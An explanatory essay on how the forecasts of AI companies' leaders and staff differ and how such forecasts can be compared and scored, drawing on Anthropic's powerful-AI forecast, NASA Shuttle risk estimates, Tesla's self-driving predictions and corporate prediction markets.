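# How leaders and staff of AI developers differ in their forecasts of AI capability

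## What counts as a gap between leaders' and staff's forecasts

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often forecast what their systems will be able to do and by when. These forecasts mostly come from leaders, meaning the founders, chief executives and other senior officers who speak or decide for the company. Governments and investors make plans based on these forecasts. Staff, meaning employees below that level, build and test the same systems, and some of them expect something different from what their leaders forecast.

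In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a web summary of its advice to the US government that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. "Powerful AI" is Anthropic's own term for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works on its own for long periods. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that can do most human work. No one outside the company knew how many of its employees agreed with the forecast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined this official forecast late that year in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He knew of nobody at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon except the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the co-founder Jack Clark, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. His impression as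 an outsider doesn't establish the size of any gap.

### Forecasts, assessments, targets and sales claims

Strictly speaking, leaders and staff differ in their forecasts when they assign different probabilities to the same event happening by the same date. Hardly any recorded remarks allow that comparison, partly because much of what people at AI companies say isn't a forecast.

A capability forecast states what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, ideally with a probability. Greenblatt, for example, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. His test was chiefly whether AI could do virtually all of AI research and development without human help by the start of July 2027. Few public remarks take this form. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to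 be proved wrong. Their project puts monthly questions to 339 experts from industry, academia and policy.

A current assessment is a judgement of what existing models can do now. Engineers and researchers at Anthropic gave one in a 2025 survey, reporting a 50% boost to their productivity, though most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Turning an assessment into a forecast requires an assumption about the speed of progress, which people often leave unstated. One engineer might delegate a tenth of the job today and conclude that full automation is far off. Another might remember that the same tools could barely do such work 18 months earlier and conclude that they will do all of it in another 18 months. Greenblatt had heard the second argument and was somewhat sympathetic to it, but it did not persuade him.

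A target is the date a company aims for, which may differ from the date it expects. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave March 2028 for automated AI research. He described the company's dates as "internal goals and goal timelines" and added that they might be quite wrong. Greenblatt could not tell how far this was a prediction and how far an ambition. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is clearer because it gives the company's confidence along with a target. In February 2026 the company set a target of 1 January 2027, with "moderate" confidence, for an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished the method in October 2026. When leaders give only a target date, an employee who calls it unrealistic may not be disagreeing with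 them, because they may privately think so too and have set the date to motivate people.

Sales claims are statements people make to win money, customers, recruits or political support. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that systems that "start to point to AGI" were "coming into view". That sentence has no date, probability or test. But a statement can be both a sales claim and a forecast. The date Anthropic forecast in March 2025 supported a list of requests to the government, including tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. Using a forecast this way does not make it false, but it is a reason to ask for the number behind it.

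### How people can seem to disagree when they do not

Two people may use the same word for different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers not drawn from any one company. Their median forecast for even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median in the same survey was 2116. A founder thinking of the first milestone and an engineer thinking of the second could therefore appear to disagree by 69 years.

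The same review distinguishes three moments that people might call the "arrival" of a capability: when it first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people use it widely in products; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Leaders of AI companies tend to mean the first moment, but their listeners often assume they mean a later one. In its coverage of Anthropic's advice to the government, Semafor wrote that Amodei expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year", though the company had written only that it would emerge.

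Jack Clark's prediction and Anthropic's staff survey also can't be compared directly. According to the news digest ainauten, Clark predicted that AI working with humans would make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Clark was predicting an actual discovery by people and AI together, while the staff were asked what AI will be capable of by a later date. An employee could therefore agree with the survey statement whether or not they think Clark is right.

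Differences in the probability people have in mind cause as much confusion as differences in definition. Suppose a founder and an engineer both see a 25% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. If the founder tells a reporter that it could come by early 2027, and the engineer gives a friend a best guess of 2030, they will seem to disagree even though their forecasts are identical.

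Anthropic's own wording varied in this way. It wrote "we expect" in its web summary but "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" in its formal submission (Anthropic, 2025). Greenblatt read the first as a probability above 50% and thought words like "could" might mean more like 25%. Reporters can also change the wording. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also "considerably further out". One article on the essay (Fortune, 2026) reported that it "may materialize" that soon. Another, published the same day (Fortune, 2026), reported that Amodei wrote that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years".

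Resolving these issues would not remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. A company's employees may therefore differ more from one another than their average forecast differs from the leadership's, so one engineer's dissent is weak evidence of a split between the two groups.

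### Where the evidence comes from

Public statements are dated and have a named speaker, so anyone can check them later. Their main weakness is that speakers choose their words for an audience. Public statements also cover leaders far better than staff, who seldom publish forecasts about their employer's products.

Surveys reach people who would never give an interview, and they produce a count, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that a change of framing can shift experts' forecast dates by ten to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. Employers also usually run company surveys themselves, and people may answer differently when their employer can see who said what. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for engineers and researchers, starts by asking for the respondent's name. It also asks how many direct reports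 each person has, so an analyst could compare managers with everyone else on identical questions.

In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if a stated event happens. If the contract sells for 30 cents, the traders put the chance at roughly 30%. Traders who bet on the official line against their own judgement can expect to lose money. But a market needs a question that will be resolved soon and beyond dispute. Sarma and colleagues write that on public markets, distant questions lock up traders' money, organisers have to reduce "AGI" to something they can check, and one rich participant can move the price when few people trade. The last problem is probably worse within a company, which has fewer potential traders. Such a market is much better suited to forecasting whether a product will ship by June than when powerful AI will exist.

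Leaks show what people say when they are not speaking for the company, though the people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of the workforce.

### Why leaders and staff might differ

A leader who expects faster progress than the average employee may simply be better informed, because leaders see more of the company. They know what every team's unreleased models can do, how much computing power the company has ordered and what the next training runs will attempt. This knowledge is relevant to forecasting. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power and investment among the few inputs to AI forecasts that have real predictive value, and they note that the best data on how much AI already speeds up AI research stays inside the companies.

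Leaders also raise money and recruit. Barfield notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Barfield that the companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting was just as suspicious of the companies' warnings about danger, which Kersting thinks make the public dependent on them. This suspicion is hard to refute because it covers both optimistic and alarming statements. It explains a vague remark about AGI coming into view better than it explains a forecast with a date two years away, which can embarrass the company if it proves wrong.

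Staff see first-hand which tasks a model fails at and how much checking its work needs. But each of them knows mainly one part of the company, and may therefore overrate or underrate a model. An engineer whose own speciality a model has just mastered, for example, may overrate it everywhere else. Employees who own shares also have much the same reason as a founder to talk up the firm's prospects. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company with "IPO hopefuls" in its ranks.

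Fear of speaking out may hide some disagreement, but it has not silenced everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic insiders had publicly warned that AI could end humanity this decade. Those warnings provide little evidence about doubts over the official forecast, since a person who fears catastrophe by 2030 presumably expects very capable AI by then.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave Barfield a different explanation for the gap between companies and academics, which is that people who think highly of present techniques are more likely to join the companies relying on them. If so, leaders and staff would hold similar views, and both would be more optimistic than outsiders.

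Evidence could in principle distinguish between these explanations. If leaders expect faster progress because they know more, the forecasts of staff who see the same plans and models should move towards the leaders' forecasts, which should also prove more accurate. If leaders predict faster progress to raise money, they should sound more cautious in private than in public.

The two groups may also reason differently. People in charge of a project tend to forecast from its plan, while someone taking the outside view forecasts from how similar past projects turned out. Greenblatt relied a good deal on the outside view for his 6%. He extrapolated the past growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and judged that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happen closer to once every ten years than every couple of years. A leader could answer that the company already has such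 a breakthrough. The outside view also depends on having a good comparison, and Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies are of limited value for AGI because nothing like it has happened before.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives a 50% chance to each of a hundred events, half of which happen, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

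The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

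Anthropic didn't give a number, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. The table also includes 25%, the weaker reading of Anthropic's words.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 6% | 0.8836 | 0.0036 |

If powerful AI does not arrive on time, the 6% forecast will score far better than the 50% one, but that outcome would be only weak evidence that the 6% forecaster was right. It has a 94% chance of happening if the 6% forecast is right and a 50% chance if the other is, so it is only 1.88 times as likely in the first case. An observer who began with no preference between the two should end up about 65% confident in the 6% forecaster. An arrival on time would be stronger evidence, since it is about eight times as likely under the 50% forecast, but even then the 6% forecaster could have been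 right, because events with a 6% chance sometimes happen.

So one outcome cannot settle who forecasts better. Five misses on unrelated questions, with the same pair of probabilities each time, would raise the odds to about 23 to 1. Five missed dates for a single milestone would be much weaker evidence, because one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could cause them all. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed for such a comparison, and they recommend forecasting intermediate milestones. Greenblatt similarly wanted Anthropic to make predictions for early and mid-2026, which would have tested its view before the main date.

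## Engineers and managers before AI labs: the Space Shuttle and Tesla's self-driving cars

Few forecasts about powerful AI can be checked yet, but enough time has passed to judge two older disputes between managers and engineers. At NASA, managers and engineers gave very different odds that a flight would destroy the Space Shuttle. At Tesla, an engineer contradicted the chief executive about how soon the company's cars would drive themselves.

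### The odds of losing a Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after hot gas leaked through a failed seal in one of its boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew on one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Both groups were estimating the same risk, so their figures can be compared directly.

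Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, gave one estimate near 1 in 100. He had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it fell towards a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. According to Feynman, 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and special care with parts and inspection might achieve better than 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. This outside view required no special knowledge of the Shuttle.

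Senior NASA officials told Ullian that the chance of failure was 1 in 100,000 and that the charges were unnecessary. They could not have got that number from flight records, because confirming so low a rate would take an enormous number of flights. In a February 1985 safety analysis, NASA argued that the Shuttle differed from earlier rockets because it carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

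*Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) describes how officials set some of the other figures. A contractor studying the boosters found a failure rate of about 1 in 40. The NASA sponsor of the study instead used "engineering judgment" and assumed 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for the change. Even after Challenger, NASA's chief engineer put the risk at 1 in 100,000, again citing engineering judgment.

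Officials were also reassured that earlier flights had survived when hot gas eroded their O-rings. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint, and that it could easily be worse on the next flight.

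To find out whether the boosters were a special case, Feynman asked about the Shuttle's main engines at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) recalled asking three engineers and a manager, Mr Lovingood, to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood had just said they would all agree because he had trained as an engineer himself, but he wrote that he could not quantify the chance. When Feynman pressed him, he put it at 1 in 100,000. The appendix gives a slightly lower figure for Marshall's engineers and adds figures for two more groups.

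| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a flight to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers' estimates therefore differed by a factor of 100 or more. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which sold the engines, gave estimates closer to those of NASA's management than to those of the engineers at Marshall.

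### What 135 flights showed

The Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011. Jones counts 133 successful missions and two losses: Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, whose heat shield failed on re-entry. That is one loss for every 67.5 flights. If each flight had carried a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 1.1 million.

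Feynman gathered his figures after the Challenger accident, when the Shuttle looked more dangerous, so a fairer test leaves that accident out. NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was about 67% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and about 0.1% under management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, making it roughly 600 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. This calculation assumes that every flight was equally risky, but *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA analysis, used 30 years of flights to trace how the Shuttle's reliability grew. Even so, no reasonable adjustment would make management's figure plausible.

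The flights are much less help in judging the engine estimates, since neither loss began in the engines. If any engine failure of the kind Feynman asked about would have destroyed the vehicle, the chance of 135 flights without one would have been about 64% at a failure rate of 1 in 300 flights and 99% at 1 in 10,000. Either Rocketdyne's engineers or Marshall's may therefore have been right.

### Why NASA's managers gave such low figures

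Feynman offered two explanations in the appendix. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. In the lecture, he combined the two. He theorized that after the Moon landings, NASA needed a new project that Congress would pay for, so its leaders exaggerated what the Shuttle could do. They then preferred not to hear about difficulties, because not knowing made it easier to be "honest" with Congress. Feynman admitted that many people had explained to him why this theory was wrong.

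There is good evidence that NASA exaggerated how often the Shuttle would fly. Jones writes that NASA head James Fletcher initially promised 60 flights a year because a high flight rate made each launch look cheap. One subordinate remembered feeling that saying the wrong thing would get the Shuttle cancelled. The Shuttle ended up averaging 4.5 flights a year, so Fletcher's forecast was about 13 times the actual rate.

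The schedule also affected how NASA judged safety. Its original rule allowed an engine part to fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit, which left no margin. Feynman noted that a high limit mattered because one of Challenger's engines would nearly reach it by the end of the flight. Some at NASA defended the change by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

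People's judgement could also change with their role. Mr Lund of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, changed his mind about the launch after swapping his "engineering hat" for his "management hat", as Feynman recounts, although he had the same data in both roles.

The gap did not extend to every part of the Shuttle programme. Feynman found that engineers and managers working on the flight computers communicated well and did not relax their standards. A separate team tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious.

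### Tesla's promised dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast self-driving Teslas since at least 2013, usually with a date. The table lists some of his forecasts. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. The car industry's scale of automation goes up to Level 5, at which a car can drive anywhere without human help. At Level 2, a driver has to supervise the car constantly.

| Date of statement | What Musk expected | Due | Outcome |
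|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Teslas drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | Missed |
| October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy | 2018 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
| February 2019 | Full self-driving without interventions | End of 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
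| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 | End of 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | A car that drives more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Missed |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Opened on time, but with a safety monitor in the car |
| July 2025 | Driverless rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
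| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the US | End of 2026 | Not yet due |

Some of these forecasts were partly targets. Musk called the cross-country drive a goal, for example, and said the July 2025 figure depended on regulators' approval. Others were definite, such as the one in February 2019, when he said that he was certain. Investors sued Tesla over its statements about self-driving, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that Musk's remarks were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. The misses are not independent evidence, because most of them concern the same milestone.

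Musk's forecast from January 2021 is the easiest to compare with an engineer's view. The Business Standard's *Tesla tells regulator that full self-driving cars may not be achieved* quotes him telling investors that he was "highly confident" of it. Six weeks later, on 9 March, officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles held a conference call with Tesla employees. According to NBC Bay Area, they asked CJ Moore, a director of software for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to address Musk's messaging about Level 5 by the end of the year "from an engineering perspective". The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) quotes a record of the answer by Miguel Acosta, head of the department's autonomous vehicles branch: "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." The officials also noted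 that Tesla was then at Level 2. The exchange became public in May, when PlainSite, a legal transparency group, published documents it had obtained through a public records request.

Moore was right about 2021, but this evidence is weaker than Feynman's because it comes from one person, in an official's paraphrase, and gives no probability. Jalopnik's *Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality* does not establish which tweet Moore meant and suggests two about a download button, though the officials' question was clearly about Level 5. Tesla also had a reason to sound modest to the officials, because California requires a permit to test autonomous cars on public roads but not to test driver assistance.

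Tesla now runs a driverless service. Its first rides without a safety monitor in the car began in Austin in January 2026, and by late November it was running unsupervised cars in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it still puts a safety driver in every car. Tesla owners who use "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" must still watch the road.

*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari, 2 December 2026) reported that Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis. Musk had expected a million by 2020. Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles included supervised driving. Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, had passed 200 million miles by August. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but that Waymo was driving seven times as many as Tesla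 each week nationally.

Musk was therefore years too early, but it would also have been wrong to take Moore's remark to mean that Tesla would never manage it. Moore gave no date, so we can't tell whether Tesla's engineers would have forecast 2026 any better than Musk did.

### Engineers are often too optimistic too

These cases are well known largely because the managers were wrong, so they don't show that engineers generally forecast better than managers. When a leader overrules doubtful engineers and succeeds, nobody sets up a commission to collect the engineers' estimates.

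Broader research does find that executives are overconfident. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey spent ten years collecting forecasts of stock market returns from senior executives, mainly finance chiefs. Each executive gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the return fell within the range only 36% of the time. Executives who gave overly narrow ranges for the market tended to do the same for their own companies' prospects.

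An overly narrow range isn't necessarily optimistic, however, because the outcome can fall above or below it. The study also didn't compare executives with their staff, and executives may share this failing with people in general. In a follow-up study, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people gave overly narrow ranges for such things as the number of eggs produced in a year.

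People who do the work themselves are also too optimistic about when they will finish. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In the best-known test, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. The researchers also found that people underestimated how long they themselves would take but not how long others would take. When people predicted their own progress, they mostly thought about their plan and neglected how similar work had gone before.

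Software developers show the same tendency. In a 2003 review of surveys, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen found that 60% to 80% of software projects overran their estimated effort or schedule, with effort exceeding the estimate by 30% to 40% on average. Commercial pressure explains some of this, because a firm that bids low is more likely to win the contract. But it can't explain the students' late theses, and employees trading in Google's internal prediction market also tended to be optimistic.

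Technical experts can also be too gloomy. Jones says the team planning the Apollo Moon missions calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely. Three died in a fire on the launch pad, but none died in space. Jones thinks the forecast helped prevent the predicted deaths by making everyone at NASA intensely careful. If so, the outcome does not show that the forecast was unreasonable when the team made it.

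### Judging a system and defending a schedule

Marshall's engineers and Moore were answering questions about systems they already operated. The engineers had seen the engines' blades crack, and Moore worked on software that still needed a driver's constant attention. Moore's answer also covered the rest of 2021, but with under ten months left, it depended mostly on the state of the software at the time. The planning fallacy is strongest when people predict how soon they will finish a piece of work, and neither the engineers nor Moore were doing that.

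Their managers had schedules to defend. NASA had justified the Shuttle to Congress by its projected flight rate, and Musk had given investors a date. Musk's incentive has since grown. According to Kothari, the targets in his $1 trillion pay package include a million robotaxis in operation.

The same distinction matters at AI companies. An employee who reports how often an unreleased model fails at a task is in much the same position as the engineers at Marshall. But an employee who predicts when the next model will automate AI research is estimating when a project they work on will be finished, and research on planning gives little reason to trust that estimate more than a founder's.

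## Internal prediction markets at Google and other companies

Several companies have run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on whether projects will finish on time or how well products will sell. Researchers can compare the market prices with outcomes and sometimes with official forecasts. These markets provide a much fuller record than one Tesla engineer's remark or a few estimates on slips of paper at NASA, but the published results don't cover AI capability.

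### How bets become a forecast

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a product ships by the end of June trades at 30 cents. An engineer who thinks the chance is only 10% values it at 10 cents and should sell any they hold. If they hold none, they can buy the opposite contract, which costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the product does not ship by then. The engineer values that contract at 90 cents, so they expect to make 20 cents on the first one they buy.

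These purchases raise the price of "not by June". The price of "ships by June" falls to match, because the two contracts together always pay $1. The engineer has a reason to keep buying until "ships by June" costs 10 cents, but their money may run out first, or a colleague who thinks the chance is 40% may start betting the other way.

How far each bet moves the price depends on the design. Google's first market matched buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does, which works badly when few people are trading. Microsoft used an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade, based on a rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson. Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, give the price of outcome *i* as

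*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ/*b*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/*b*)

where *s*ᵢ is the number of contracts sold on that outcome and *b* is a constant the organiser chooses. A larger *b* makes prices harder to move. If *b* is 100, an engineer who spends $20 on "not by June" lowers the price of "ships by June" from 30 cents to about 25 cents. Lowering it all the way to 10 cents would cost about $110. The company covers the program's losses, which can't exceed about $120 if trading opened at 30 cents.

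A confident employee with a large balance can therefore outweigh many colleagues who hold mild opinions or never trade, and the market price doesn't show how common a view is among staff. Most companies use play money, so prizes also affect how people trade. If only the top trader wins something, people have a reason to gamble on long shots they don't believe in. Berg and Proebsting, who ran markets at Microsoft, prefer to convert play money into raffle tickets, although they found that traders resent it when someone with a small balance wins.

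### Accuracy at Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), the main study of these markets, covers Google, Ford and an anonymous "Firm X". Their 2013 draft, which describes three quite different markets, identifies Firm X as Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. Cowgill had helped set up Google's market as an employee, and Zitzewitz had been a visiting scientist at Google.

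| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Selected marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 hand-picked employees |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
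| Squared error compared with company experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

The last row uses the average squared error, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. A 26% reduction means the typical miss was about 14% smaller, a modest but useful improvement.

Ford provides the strictest comparison. Its professional forecasters predicted weekly sales of six vehicle models, and hardly any of the traders could see those forecasts. With only 13 weeks of data, a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the market and the forecasters were equally accurate. The forecasters also knew things that the traders didn't, since the best combination of the two forecasts gave roughly a third of the weight to the forecasters'.

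At Google and Koch, the "experts" were the people who helped write the questions. For a market on Gmail's growth, for example, the product manager would divide the possible numbers of users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. Cowgill and Zitzewitz treat those ranges as a forecast, but acknowledge that the experts may have put less effort into them than Ford's forecasters did into theirs.

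None of these studies directly compares leaders with staff. The experts were forecasters and product managers, and managers could also trade in Google's market. The Google comparison covered only demand for its products, so it didn't test whether traders predicted project completion dates better than managers did. Google's traders were most biased when forecasting those dates.

### Who was too optimistic at Google

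In many of Google's markets, traders bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, known as Objectives and Key Results. Google advised teams to choose goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, so a trader who put the chance of meeting one at 65% was not contradicting the leadership.

Traders were nevertheless too hopeful. After allowing for other biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts on the best outcomes for Google cost about 10 cents too much per dollar of possible payout. The excess was largest, at about 24 cents, for contracts on finishing projects on time, an outcome Google's own employees controlled, though that figure rests on only 38 markets. Traders showed no clear optimism about product quality or demand, and they were too pessimistic about outside news.

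Some employees may have bet on their own projects to impress their managers. But sincere optimism must have played a part, because prices for good outcomes rose by three or four cents after Google's shares gained 2%, and the effect was gone a day later. People trying to impress a manager would have no obvious reason to bet more optimistically when the share price rose.

At Google, optimistic bets came disproportionately from project members and their friends, although only the result for friends is statistically clear. These two groups made just 10% of trades. New employees were also more optimistic than others. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they mistook the company's goals for forecasts. Being close to a particular project did not improve employees' bets, but technical knowledge did. Programmers and other engineers earned about nine cents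 more per contract than their colleagues.

Colleagues' opinions weren't independent either. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of one another traded similarly, so a thousand traders may hold far fewer than a thousand separate opinions.

The optimism faded with practice. Contracts on good outcomes were overpriced by about 21 cents at the start of the period, but the bias had disappeared by the end. Experienced traders bet against overpriced contracts, and people who lost money tended to stop trading. Google settled its markets every quarter, so traders soon found out when they were wrong. Traders in a market on whether powerful AI will exist several years from now would not find out until it was too late to use what they learned.

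The evidence of optimism at other companies is weaker. Ford's traders overrated new car features, especially those that divided opinion among employees. But they could express optimism only by buying, so a general preference for buying over selling could also explain the result. Koch's traders showed almost no bias, but nearly all of their questions concerned events outside the company.

### Markets that disagreed with official forecasts

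*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes an earlier experiment at Hewlett-Packard. It produced 12 forecasts over three years, mostly of a product's monthly sales three months ahead. The organisers chose small groups from different parts of the business and let them trade for a week, at lunchtime and in the evening. Each contract covered a range of possible sales and paid $1 if the result fell within it.

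The markets predicted better than Hewlett-Packard's usual methods. Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts appeared only after trading closed, and anecdotal evidence suggests that the forecasters sometimes used the markets' results. If so, the markets may have improved the official forecasts.

Other methods may combine the opinions of so few people better than trading does. In experiments in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001), a formula that adjusted for each person's attitude to risk predicted far better than a small market, and better than the best individual.

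Project deadlines are closer to what people at an AI company might disagree about. In 1998, Gerhard Ortner wrote about markets on project deadlines at Siemens. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite his work as the start of research on corporate markets, but don't report how the forecasts turned out.

Microsoft ran about a dozen markets on schedules in six product groups. In the presentation *Prediction Markets at Microsoft*, Berg (2007) called them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The date with the highest price was usually right, and when it was wrong, the product usually shipped in the period just before or after. However, Berg helped run the programme and acknowledged that there was too little data to score the markets properly and often no official forecast to compare them with.

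According to Bayesian Investor's *Prediction Markets Summit* (2005), Todd Proebsting, who started Microsoft's markets, told a 2005 conference that one market had predicted a product's shipping date much better than the product's manager did. The price still fluctuated because the contract did not make clear what would happen if the team cut features to meet the deadline. A market on an AI model's release date would need to address this too, since a company could meet its date by releasing a weaker model.

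Staff markets can also be badly wrong. In 1990 Hanson helped create one at Xanadu, a software company working on an early alternative to the World Wide Web. Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* reports that employees and consultants bet on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. The price opened at about 70%. Autodesk, the parent company, withdrew its support in 1992, and Xanadu had still not delivered the product when Deng died.

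One miss at 70% doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable, but former participants have described what they think went wrong. All the active traders were software developers who knew little about what was happening at Autodesk. A participant quoted by Overcoming Bias remembered the people on the project as very confident and those on the periphery as more doubtful. Traders also had to bet under their own names, which may have discouraged anyone who didn't want to look disloyal.

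### Google's two markets

Google's first market, called Prophit, began as a side project by a group of employees. IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well* reports that more than a thousand people had bet on 146 events, including launch dates and office openings, by the time Google described the market publicly in 2005. They used play money called Goobles. One question, cited in Boulton's *Grab Your Goobles at Google* (2008), was whether the company would open an office in Russia.

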